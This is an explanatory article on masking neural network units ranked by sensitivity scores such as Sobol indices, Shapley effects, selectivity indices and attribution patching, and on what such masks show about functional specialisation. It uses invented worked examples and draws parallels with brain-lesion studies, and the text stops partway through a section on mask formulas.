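# Masking Neural Network Units by Their Sensitivity, and What It Shows about Functional Specialisation

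## What are units, masks and functional specialisation?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides in advance which parts will handle colour or beaks, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the parts do. One way is to disable a few parts of the trained network, run it again and see which answers change. Neurologists have used similar reasoning since the nineteenth century to study the brain through patients with injuries. This reasoning is harder than it looks, mostly because a part can be "specialised" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

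### Layers, units and activations

A layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. One row of weights, together with its constant, makes up a neuron. The number that the neuron produces for a given input is its activation:

$$a_i = g(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $w_i$ holds the neuron's weights, $b_i$ is its constant and $g$ is the nonlinear function. The activations of one layer are the input to the next.

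Classic image classifiers rely mainly on convolutional layers, which use small filters. The network slides each filter over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter therefore produces a grid of activations, called its feature map or channel, with high values wherever its pattern appears. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a scene classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 channels. One of them had high values on aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar".

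Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used "unit" to mean either a single neuron or an entire feature map. Using one term is convenient because the same experiments work on both, but a feature map may have thousands of activations per input, while a neuron has one.

Nearly all current language models use the transformer design, which alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position by itself. A feed-forward layer expands its input into a wider hidden layer, typically four times as wide, and then projects it back. The units in most masking studies of language models are the neurons of that hidden layer. Following Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, one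 can write the layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i + b, \qquad a_i = \phi(x \cdot k_i + b_i)$$

Each neuron compares the input with its own vector $k_i$ and then adds another vector $v_i$ to the output, scaled by the activation $a_i$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading $k_i$ as a pattern in the preceding text and $v_i$ as a prediction of the words that tend to follow it. Many recent models compute $a_i$ as the product of two projections of the input, but they still sum the vectors $v_i$ scaled by their activations, so setting one activation to zero removes exactly one term from the sum.

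Large language models have many units. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and focused on the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. That was still between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

### Vary, score, mask, compare

Much of the work on image classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50 per class for validation. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's highest-ranked class is correct. Per-class accuracy is top-1 accuracy on the images of a single class.

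A mask can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. Each class makes up a thousandth of the images in ImageNet's validation set, so a mask that only stopped the network recognising one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place. Silencing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

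Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, worked with three ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, whose top-1 accuracies without any interference were 56.3%, 68.9% and 69.7%. Their experiment follows a sequence that, with variations, runs through the whole field:

1. Vary an input variable. Kharyuk and colleagues used twelve controlled changes to the image, among them blurring it, erasing a rectangle, rotating it and shifting its hue. They applied several at once, so as to catch interactions.
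2. Score the units. For each unit, measure how much of the variation in its activation goes with the variable in question.
3. Mask the top-ranked units. While the network runs, change their activations, for instance by setting them to zero, halving them or multiplying them by 1.5.
4. Compare the predictions with those of the untouched network, overall and, better, class by class.

A mask can cover part of a unit instead of the whole. Kharyuk and colleagues scored every position of a feature map separately, so their masks could cover one corner of a map and leave the rest. The comparison in the last step needs a control, since almost any damage may reduce accuracy somewhat. A suitable control, which Zhou and colleagues used, is a mask over the same number of randomly chosen units.

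Masking resembles pruning, an older technique that removes units permanently. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the main purpose of pruning as making networks small enough for devices with limited resources. Engineers often retrain a pruned network so that the remaining units compensate for the missing ones. In a masking experiment, retraining would repair the damage that the researcher wants to see, so Bau and colleagues did none.

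Dropout silences a random subset of units at each step of training, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them, and is normally turned off after training. A mask is applied after training to units the researcher has picked, and leaves the weights unchanged. Kharyuk and colleagues liken it to the temporary effect of injecting a drug into a brain. In code, masking sometimes does change the weights. Zhou and colleagues set a unit's weights and constant to zero, which in a plain convolutional network has the same effect as zeroing its activations and is as easy to undo.

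### Three meanings of "specialised"

In the weakest sense, a unit is specialised if it responds to something. For example, its activation changes when the hue changes, or is higher for beds than for anything else. Kharyuk and colleagues define specialisation this way, as sensitivity to a property of the input. Neuroscientists have long done something similar when they look for a neuron's preferred stimulus, and Barrett and colleagues describe how the practice carried over to artificial networks. Measuring sensitivity requires only observation, so researchers can do it for every unit at once.

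Measuring a unit's response does not show whether the rest of the network uses that response. Bau and colleagues ask whether a unit's activity on trees is a spurious correlation or has a causal role. Han and colleagues give a grammatical example. A model should continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". Many neurons may have different activations for "keys" and "key" without affecting the choice of verb. Han and colleagues therefore score each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation by an estimate of how strongly the model's answer depends on it, so a neuron needs both to rank high.

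A stronger claim is that a unit is necessary for some function, meaning that masking the unit impairs the function. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* argues that lesions remain authoritative in neuroscience because they can show necessity, while brain imaging alone shows only statistical association. But a unit can be necessary for a function without being what most people would call specialised for it, just as a radio needs its power cable though the cable isn't specialised for music.

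The strongest claim adds that the unit is necessary for one function and not for others. Bau and colleagues came close to showing this for ski resorts when they removed the 20 units, out of 512, whose individual removal most harmed the network's ability to recognise them. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is good evidence that the damage was uneven, but weaker evidence that the other classes were spared. An average loss of 0.7 points over 365 classes adds up to about 255 points, so several other classes could have lost a lot of accuracy without lowering the average further.

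Whether a unit is selectively necessary for a function depends on which other functions it is tested against. A unit that seems selective when tested against ten others may also be necessary for an eleventh. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found, in one series of experiments, that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some for none.

An invented case shows how far apart the three claims can lie. Suppose that a classifier sorts photographs of twenty bird species. Ten of them differ from their nearest lookalikes in colour and ten in shape, and the network gets 90% right in both groups. One unit in a middle layer reacts strongly whenever somebody shifts the hue of a picture, and it tops the ranking for hue. Masking it could turn out in any of these ways:

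| | Accuracy on species that differ in colour | Accuracy on species that differ in shape |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome A | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome B | 60% | 61% |
| Outcome C | 60% | 89% |

In outcome A, the unit responds to hue but the network does not depend on it, perhaps because later layers give it almost no weight or another unit carries the same information. In outcome B, the network depends on the unit for recognising birds in general; the same unit may also detect the bird's outline against the sky. A researcher who tested only the colour group could not tell B from C. Only outcome C supports the claim that the unit serves colour and not shape. The unit's score for hue is the same in every row because it is measured before any masking.

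A low score also does not prove that a unit is unused. A unit whose activation hardly changes from picture to picture will rank near the bottom for every variable, but later layers may still depend on that steady value. Setting it to zero could disrupt recognition of all twenty species, which is one reason the choice of replacement value matters.

### Single and double dissociation

Outcome C is what neuropsychologists call a single dissociation, in which damage to one place impairs one function and leaves another intact. Inferring functions from damage goes back to Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, who linked language to particular areas of the brain. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts the best-known case of the twentieth century, that of the patient H.M., who lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and the tissue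 around it. In *Methods matter*, Bell and Bultitude (2018) describe the usual order of work, in which a researcher first establishes that activity in a region changes along with some behaviour, and then interferes with the region to find out whether the behaviour depends on it. Scoring units and then masking them follows the same order in a network.

A single dissociation cannot show whether a deficit comes from the loss of a specific process or from some more general impairment, as *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) points out. In the bird classifier, the network gets 90% of the colour species right, but it may do so by narrow margins. Damage almost anywhere would then cause errors on those species first, and the unit would look like a colour specialist only because they were the easiest to disrupt.

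Suppose that masking a different unit has the opposite effect, bringing the shape species down to 57% and leaving the colour species at 88%. General fragility can't explain both results, because each group of species would have to be more fragile than the other. This is a double dissociation, in which masking set A damages function 1 and spares function 2, and masking set B does the reverse. It is much stronger evidence than either half alone, but it is not proof. Zavaglia and colleagues list brain lesions for which even this reasoning fails.

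The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who studied veterans with brain injuries, introduced the term in the 1950s. According to the memoir *Hans-Lukas Teuber* (Hurvich, Jameson and Rosenblith, 1987), he designed the principle to compensate for the difficulty of verifying where in the brain a lesion lay. Masking a network avoids this difficulty because the masked units are known exactly. But both fields share the problem of fragility, which is the reason to apply the principle to networks.

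In other respects, damage is easier to study in a network than in a brain. Stroke damage follows the blood vessels and rarely matches the borders between functional areas. Bell and Bultitude note that doctors may not test a patient until weeks or years afterwards, when the brain may have reorganised. Drugs that temporarily shut down a region of an animal's brain typically need 10 to 20 minutes to take full effect and some hours to wear off. A mask lasts only as long as the researcher applies it, so the same network can be used for both halves of a double dissociation, with every unit intact in between.

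Researchers have renewed the comparison with brain damage as language models have grown. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies a test battery based on human language disorders to damaged models, but denies that the models have clinical aphasia. The aim is to learn how the kind of breakdown depends on which component is damaged. Han and colleagues tested selective necessity on a scale that would be impossible with patients. They used 46 tasks, including subject-verb agreement, mental arithmetic and guessing how somebody feels. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they masked the top neurons for one task and measured the model on the other.

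## How are units ranked by their sensitivity to an input variable?

Units are ranked by a score that measures how strongly each unit's activation depends on the variable of interest. Several such scores come from global sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics that engineers apply to computer simulations. Engineers vary all of a simulation's inputs at random and calculate what share of the variation in the output is associated with each input. Kharyuk and colleagues applied this method to an image classifier, treating each activation as an output and the changes to the image as some of the inputs. The resulting scores measure how a unit responds but do not show whether the network uses the response.

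### Splitting up a unit's variance

Write $f$ for the activation of one unit, or of one position in a feature map, and let it depend on two variables that the researcher controls: a hue shift $h$ and the class of the photograph, $c$. Assume for now that the two are independent, so that knowing the hue shift tells you nothing about the class. As the researcher draws both at random, $f$ varies, and its variance is its average squared distance from its mean. To split the variance into shares, first split $f$ itself:

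$$f(h,c) = f_0 + f_h(h) + f_c(c) + f_{hc}(h,c)$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean activation, $E[f]$. The term $f_h(h) = E[f \mid h] - f_0$ is the average activation over all photographs with hue shift $h$, whatever their class, minus the overall mean. The term $f_c(c)$ is defined the same way for class. The interaction term, $f_{hc}$, is whatever remains. It is large for a unit whose activation rises with the hue shift on frogs and falls on fire engines.

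Each of the last three terms averages to zero over any one of its variables. It follows that the product of any two different terms also averages to zero. For $f_h$ and $f_c$ this is because independence allows one to multiply the separate averages, $E[f_h f_c] = E[f_h]\,E[f_c] = 0$. For $f_h$ and $f_{hc}$ it is because, at any fixed $h$, the interaction averages to zero over the classes. So when one squares $f - f_0$ and takes the mean, all the cross terms vanish:

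$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = V_h + V_c + V_{hc}$$

Here $V_h$ is the variance of $f_h$, and the other terms are defined in the same way. The same argument works for any number of variables and gives one piece of variance for every combination of them. Kharyuk and colleagues divided their twelve image changes into a set of five and a set of seven. The set of five gave them eight variables: the five changes, the class of the photograph, whether it came from the training or the validation data, and the order in which they applied the changes. (Order can matter because rotating a picture before erasing a rectangle gives a different result from erasing first.) Eight variables make 255 combinations, which is too many to examine one by one, so researchers summarise the pieces with one of three indices.

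The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of the variance that a variable explains by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The total Sobol index adds every piece in which the variable takes part, interactions included. With $x_{\sim i}$ for all the variables except $x_i$, it is

$$S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_{\sim i}])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

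The last form is the variance caused by varying $x_i$ alone while everything else is held fixed, averaged over the settings of everything else.

The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and the difference between them is the share due to interactions. Each interaction counts in full for every variable that takes part in it, so the total indices of all the variables can add up to more than 1. The Shapley effect removes this double counting by dividing each interaction equally among its participants. For independent variables,

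$$Sh_i = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{S_u}{|u|}$$

where the sum runs over all combinations $u$ that contain variable $i$, $|u|$ is the number of variables in the combination, and $S_u$ is its piece of the variance as a share of the whole. With only hue and class, the Shapley effect of hue is its first-order index plus half the interaction. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, note that for independent inputs the Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and the total index.

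### Three invented units

Suppose that $h$ and $c$ are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1, with $c$ now a number that is positive for some classes and negative for others. Three units in the same layer have these activations (negative values are allowed, to keep the arithmetic simple):

$$A = 3h + c \qquad B = 0.1h \qquad C = hc$$

For unit A, the average activation at a given hue shift is $3h$, which has variance 9. Class contributes a variance of 1 and there is no interaction, so hue explains 90% of the variance. Unit B depends only on hue, so hue explains all of its variance, but that variance is only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. For unit C, the average activation at a given hue shift is $h \cdot E[c] = 0$, so the first-order index of hue is 0. The first-order index of class is also 0. Unit C has variance $E[h^2]\,E[c^2] = 1$, all of which comes from the interaction between hue and class.

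| Unit | Variance | First-order index of hue | Total index of hue | Shapley effect of hue | Variance involving hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3h + c | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| B = 0.1h | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| C = hc | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A researcher who looked only at first-order indices would discard unit C, although its activation changes with the hue of nearly every picture. Kharyuk and colleagues found similar cases in real networks. When they blurred a small elliptical patch of each image, some units had a first-order index for the blur near zero but a total index clearly above zero. The order in which they applied the image changes had low first-order indices and high total indices throughout, so it mattered mainly in combination with other variables.

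The total index has the opposite drawback. Unit C has a total index of 1 for both hue and class, so it would top both rankings, and a mask built from either would silence it. Kharyuk and colleagues found total indices less specific, so they left them out of their search for the classes most sensitive to each image change. The Shapley effect is a compromise, but it shrinks quickly as more variables interact. If a unit's variance came entirely from an interaction among all eight variables, each variable would have a total index of 1 but a Shapley effect of only 0.125.

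### Why the top-ranked unit may hardly matter

Unit B ranks first on all three indices in the table, tied with C on one. But setting B to zero removes a signal with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with about 3.2 for A. If the next layer gives both units the same weight, silencing B disturbs that layer about thirty times less than silencing A. Each index is a share of the unit's own variance, and B's share is 100% only because nothing but the input variable affects B.

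One remedy is to rank units by absolute variance. The last column of the table does this by multiplying each unit's variance by its total index, which puts A first and B a distant last. But a relative index has an advantage, because absolute variance can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. The size of an activation is partly arbitrary. In a network whose nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, you can divide a unit's incoming weights and its constant by 10, multiply its outgoing weights by 10, and get exactly the same answer for every image. The unit's variance falls by a factor of 100, but its Sobol indices don't change.

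A unit's importance also depends on what later layers do with its activation. Suppose they multiply B by 100 and A by 0.01. Then B contributes $10h$ to the result and A contributes $0.03h + 0.01c$, so B matters more. If the weights are swapped, B hardly matters. The units' activations are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them alone can distinguish the two.

Kharyuk and colleagues found no link between their relative scores and the overall variability of the units, which they measured by variance and by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean). In one feature map of AlexNet, the places most sensitive to removing colour had low coefficients of variation, while those most sensitive to changes in colour saturation had high ones. A high rank is therefore little evidence of whether a unit resembles A or B, and a mask over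 the top-ranked activations may contain many of both.

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed Sobol indices for a much smaller network, which predicts diabetes from eight facts about a patient through a single hidden layer of ten neurons. Blood pressure and insulin had a very large influence on the hidden layer but a weaker one on the output, while glucose, body mass index and age kept their influence. Ranking the hidden neurons by sensitivity to blood pressure would therefore have given high scores for a variable that had little effect on the prediction.

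### When input variables depend on each other

The derivation above assumes that the input variables are independent, but in the experiments they sometimes are not. In the design that Kharyuk and colleagues used for Sobol indices, every image goes through all the changes in a set. After five or seven changes, a picture may no longer look much like a photograph, so they made a second design in which a random switch turns each change on or off. When the switch for rotation is off, the angle is zero; when it is on, the angle can be anything from −10 to 10 degrees. The switch and the angle are therefore dependent.

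With dependent variables, $E[f_h f_c]$ no longer has to be zero, and the variance of a unit no longer splits in a unique way. Iooss and Prieur work through a case that fits unit B. Let the activation depend on hue alone, but let hue and class be normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, as they might be in a collection where most of the frogs are green. Then

$$S_h = 1, \quad S_c = \rho^2; \qquad S_{Th} = 1 - \rho^2, \quad S_{Tc} = 0; \qquad Sh_h = 1 - \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}, \quad Sh_c = \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}$$

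For $\rho = 0.8$, the first-order indices are 1 and 0.64, which add up to 1.64, and the total indices are 0.36 and 0. Neither pair can represent shares of a whole, and the total index of hue is below its first-order index. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) warns that with dependent inputs, first-order effects can sum to more than the variance of the output, and total effects to less. The Shapley effects are 0.68 and 0.32, which still add up to 1.

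To see why they do, one needs the general definition. Let $v(u) = \mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_u])/\mathrm{Var}(f)$ be the share of the variance that one can explain by knowing the variables in a set $u$. With $d$ variables,

$$Sh_i = \sum_{u \not\ni i} \frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(u \cup \{i\}) - v(u)\bigr]$$

Suppose we reveal the variables one at a time. The formula measures how much the explained share grows when we reveal variable $i$, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, hue adds 1 if it comes first and 0.36 if it comes after class, so its average is 0.68. The gains in any one order add up to the total explained share, so the averages do too. The rule comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its players. The statistician Art Owen proposed applying it to variance.

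For unit B, class has a Shapley effect of 0.32 even though it is not in the unit's formula, because class carries information about hue. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Shapley effects, despite their tidy sum, cannot separate interaction from dependence. A Shapley effect of 0.5 for class could come from unit C, whose activation depends on hue and class jointly, or from unit B in a collection where hue and class are perfectly correlated. A value near zero is easier to interpret. According to Iooss and Prieur, it means the variable contributes nothing significant, whether alone, through interactions or through correlations.

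The input variables in Kharyuk and colleagues' study depend on each other in a narrower way. The switch for rotation affects the angle of rotation, but neither affects the hue shift. They could therefore have grouped each switch with its own settings and computed Sobol indices for the groups, which are independent of one another. The case for Shapley effects is stronger with unaltered photographs, where the researcher cannot choose which colours go with which classes.

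### What the estimates cost

The indices have to be estimated from samples because nobody can average over all possible hue shifts and photographs. The standard method, pick-freeze, compares pairs of inputs that share one variable and differ in all the others. If the two activations in such pairs tend to be high together and low together, the shared variable must be responsible. Their covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_i])$, the numerator of the first-order index. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* that computing all first-order and total indices requires $N(d+2)$ runs of the model for $d$ variables, where $N$ is the number of independent starting samples.

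Kharyuk and colleagues used a version that takes $N(2d+2)$ runs and also provides indices for pairs of variables. For AlexNet and the first set of image changes, they chose $N = 2^{17}$. With eight variables, this gives $2^{17} \times 18 = 2{,}359{,}296$ samples per activation. Each run of the network yields every activation, so the 205,672 activations they recorded in AlexNet could share the same images. For VGG11, which has about 1.5 million activations at the points they recorded, they reduced the number of samples to 589,824.

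Shapley effects take more computation to estimate. The first set of changes had 15 variables to put in order, because each switch and each setting counted separately. These have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so Kharyuk and colleagues drew 256 at random. For every variable in every order, they took 64 sets of values for the variables held fixed and, for each set, 16 draws of the rest, which makes 3,932,160 samples for AlexNet.

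The number of runs grows with the number of input variables, so the choice of what to count as a variable matters a great deal. Miao and Matveev used 65,536 sample points for their eight medical variables, and judged the method practically impossible for the pixels of a large convolutional network. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $N = 65{,}536$ the standard approach would need about 201 million runs. Kharyuk and colleagues avoided this by varying a handful of properties of the whole image instead of its pixels.

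Portone and colleagues developed an alternative that takes less computation, for use when many inputs and outputs already exist and new ones cannot be chosen. It sorts the samples into bins by the value of one input, averages the output variance within the bins, and attributes the rest of the variance to that input. The number of runs no longer depends on the number of inputs. But the method covers only first-order indices, since total indices require far more samples, and a poor choice of bins can bias the estimates even when the sample is large.

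Sampling noise can also inflate the estimates. In a test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, where the true indices of 990 inputs were around 0.0001, the estimates of Portone and colleagues added up to far more than the theoretical limit of 1. Noise can distort rankings of units too, because picking the highest of 200,000 estimates tends to select those that are too high by chance. Using millions of samples reduces this noise, but anyone who uses fewer should check that the same units rank highest in a second sample.

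### Simpler scores

Many studies use scores that need only ordinary labelled images or a set of image pairs. The best known is the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, adapted from measures that neuroscientists use for single brain cells:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation over all other classes. For a feature map, one first averages the activation over its positions. A unit with a mean of 2 on ladybirds and 0.5 on everything else has an index of 0.6. The index is 0 if the unit's mean is the same for all classes and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which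 measures how much one learns about the class from the activation.

A second score with the same name can give a different ranking. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) uses only the images that activate a neuron most, up to 100 of them. Its index is $(N-M)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of these images and $M$ is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of the neuron's activation on them. If it takes ten classes to reach that share across 100 images, the index is still 0.91. A neuron whose top 100 images all show ladybirds scores 1, even if it is nearly as active on thousands of other pictures. In that case, the index of Morcos and colleagues would be close to 0.

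Rafegas and colleagues also defined a colour selectivity index. They averaged a neuron's top images into one picture, weighting each image by how strongly it activates the neuron, and measured how far the main direction of colour variation in that picture departs from the axis between black and white. Unlike a measure of sensitivity to hue, this index is computed without changing the colour of any image. If most photographs of a certain mushroom are red, a neuron that detected the mushroom purely by its outline would get a reddish average picture and could score as colour selective. Shifting the hue of those photographs, however, would not change its activation.

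Other scores start from pairs of inputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, paired each image with an adversarial copy, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. Their score is the mean absolute change in activation over $N$ pairs:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{D}\,\lVert f(x_n) - f(x'_n) \rVert_1$$

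The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over the $D$ positions of a feature map. They then took the $k$ units with the highest scores in each layer. The formula works for any paired change, including a hue shift. If $h$ increases by 1, unit A changes by 3, unit B by 0.1 and unit C by the absolute value of $c$, which averages about 0.8 if $c$ is normally distributed. This score therefore ranks the units A, C, B, which moves B from first to last. Because the score measures absolute change, it depends on the arbitrary scale of the activations, as absolute variance does.

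Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, wanted to know how much of a layer encodes the shape of objects and how much their surface texture. They repainted photographs in five different textures. Two versions of the same photograph share their shapes, while two different photographs in the same texture share only that. For each unit they computed the correlation between its activations $a$ and $b$ on the two members of a pair:

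$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}}$$

If the activations are normally distributed, this correlation gives a lower bound on the mutual information between them, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$. The correlation also equals the first-order Sobol index of a variable when the members of a pair share that variable and everything else is drawn independently, by the pick-freeze argument above. Islam and colleagues added up the scores over a layer and converted them into estimated numbers of units. For the last stage of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which has 2,048 units, they estimated 349 for shape and 692 for texture. These figures apportion the layer as a whole, so they do not identify particular units to mask.

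For networks that perform several tasks, one can compare how much a unit varies in each. With $V_1$ for the variance of its activation across the inputs of task 1 and $V_2$ for task 2, the fractional task variance is

$$\frac{V_1 - V_2}{V_1 + V_2}$$

The measure runs from −1, for a unit that varies only in task 2, to 1, for a unit that varies only in task 1. It comes from a study of recurrent networks by Yang and colleagues (2019), which Han and colleagues cite as an early example of neurons that each take part in only one of many tasks. Recurrent networks process their input over time, so the variances are averaged over the time steps of a trial.

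Multiplying all of a unit's activations by the same positive constant does not change its class selectivity, correlation score or fractional task variance. A unit like B can therefore reach the top of these rankings too.

### Attribution patching

A score that estimates a unit's effect on the output has to take the rest of the network into account. Activation patching measures this effect directly. It runs the network on one input, replaces the unit's activation with the one it has on a paired input, lets the later layers recompute, and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every unit and every pair. The models of Han and colleagues have more than a million neurons each, and their tasks have up to 2,664 pairs.

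Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut, which Han and colleagues used to score their neurons. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation moves slightly. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two activations gives an estimate of the effect of swapping them:

$$F(a'_i) - F(a_i) \;\approx\; (a'_i - a_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}$$

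Here $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are the unit's activations on the two inputs, and $F$ is a number computed from the output, such as the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all units at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the procedure takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

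In the earlier case, where later layers multiply A by 0.01 and B by 100, A scores $3 \times 0.01 = 0.03$ and B scores $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ for a pair of images whose hue shifts differ by 1. If the weights are swapped, A scores 300 and B scores 0.001. The arbitrary scale of the activations no longer matters either, since dividing a unit's activations by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the product unchanged.

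Attribution patching requires more choices than a Sobol index. The researcher must choose the input pairs and the output to track, and a unit's score holds only for those choices. Han and colleagues built pairs that differ in one relevant detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so that little changes besides the correct answer. They read the activations at the last position before the answer, summed the scores over all pairs of a task, and kept only neurons whose original activation favoured the right answer. The network may also need a high-scoring unit for everything else, as in outcome B of the bird example.

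The shortcut also assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate over the whole swap. Suppose a later unit passes on only the part of A's activation above 2. Moving A from 0 to 3 then raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the score is zero too. When A moves from 3 to 0, the gradient at 3 is 1, so the score predicts a drop of 3, but the output drops by only 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the errors in language models mainly to this kind of bending in the later layers. For a single neuron and an activation difference $\delta$, the leading error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 F''(a_i)$, where $F''$ measures how fast the gradient changes. This curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the error term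 for the whole network, which takes one additional backward pass. They divide it by the original score to measure reliability. If the ratio is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. For large swaps, they repeat the correction in several small steps, which reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

This matters more in some models than in others. *AtP* (2024) compared attribution patching with several other approximations and found it the best of them, but it can miss important components when an attention layer is so saturated that small changes have no effect on it, or when large positive and negative effects cancel out. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated with measured effects in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns images and spoken or written commands into robot movements. The correlation was 0.089,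 indistinguishable from zero. Changes of direction in the command had the largest positive estimated effect, but their measured effect was negative.

A few exact measurements can correct many estimates, because the errors follow patterns. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) give a small example with the language model GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the error. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components are also wrong in the same direction. The researchers therefore measured a small sample exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the median error. In a 9-billion-parameter model, this made neuron scores 17% to 26% more accurate than using the same computing time to check the highest scores.

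All these corrections apply to swapping one unit at a time. A mask usually changes hundreds or thousands of units together, and the effect of changing one can then depend on the changes to the others. Zhang and Wang note that swapping units jointly adds an error term for every pair of units, and their method leaves these terms out because finding them all would take too much computation. So even with perfect scores for single units, we couldn't be sure what masking all the top-ranked units together would do.

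## What does a mask put in place of a unit's activation?

A mask can replace a unit's activation with a scaled version of it, a constant such as zero or the unit's average, or the activation from a different input. It must supply some number because the next layer's weighted sum needs one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that even zero is an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. The choice matters because a mask can do damage both by removing information and by feeding later layers a number that never occurred there in training.

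### Scaling activations by their sensitivity

Kharyuk and colleagues built their masks directly from the sensitivity scores. Each activation $a$ has a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for the image change in question, and the two simplest masks multiply by it:

$$a' = s\,a \qquad \text{or} \qquad a' = (1-s)\,a$$

The first formula spares the most sensitive activations and damps the others, and the second does the reverse. The first also damps activations much more overall. For the set of five image changes, an activation's eight first-order indices add up to at most 1. Averaged over the eight masks built from them, an activation keeps at most an eighth of its size under the first formula and at least seven eighths under the second. So if accuracy collapses under the first kind of mask, the reason may simply be that the mask reduced nearly every activation.

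The third kind of mask changes only the top-ranked activations:

$$a' = \begin{cases} \alpha\, a & \text{if } s \text{ is above the } q\text{-th quantile of its layer} \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

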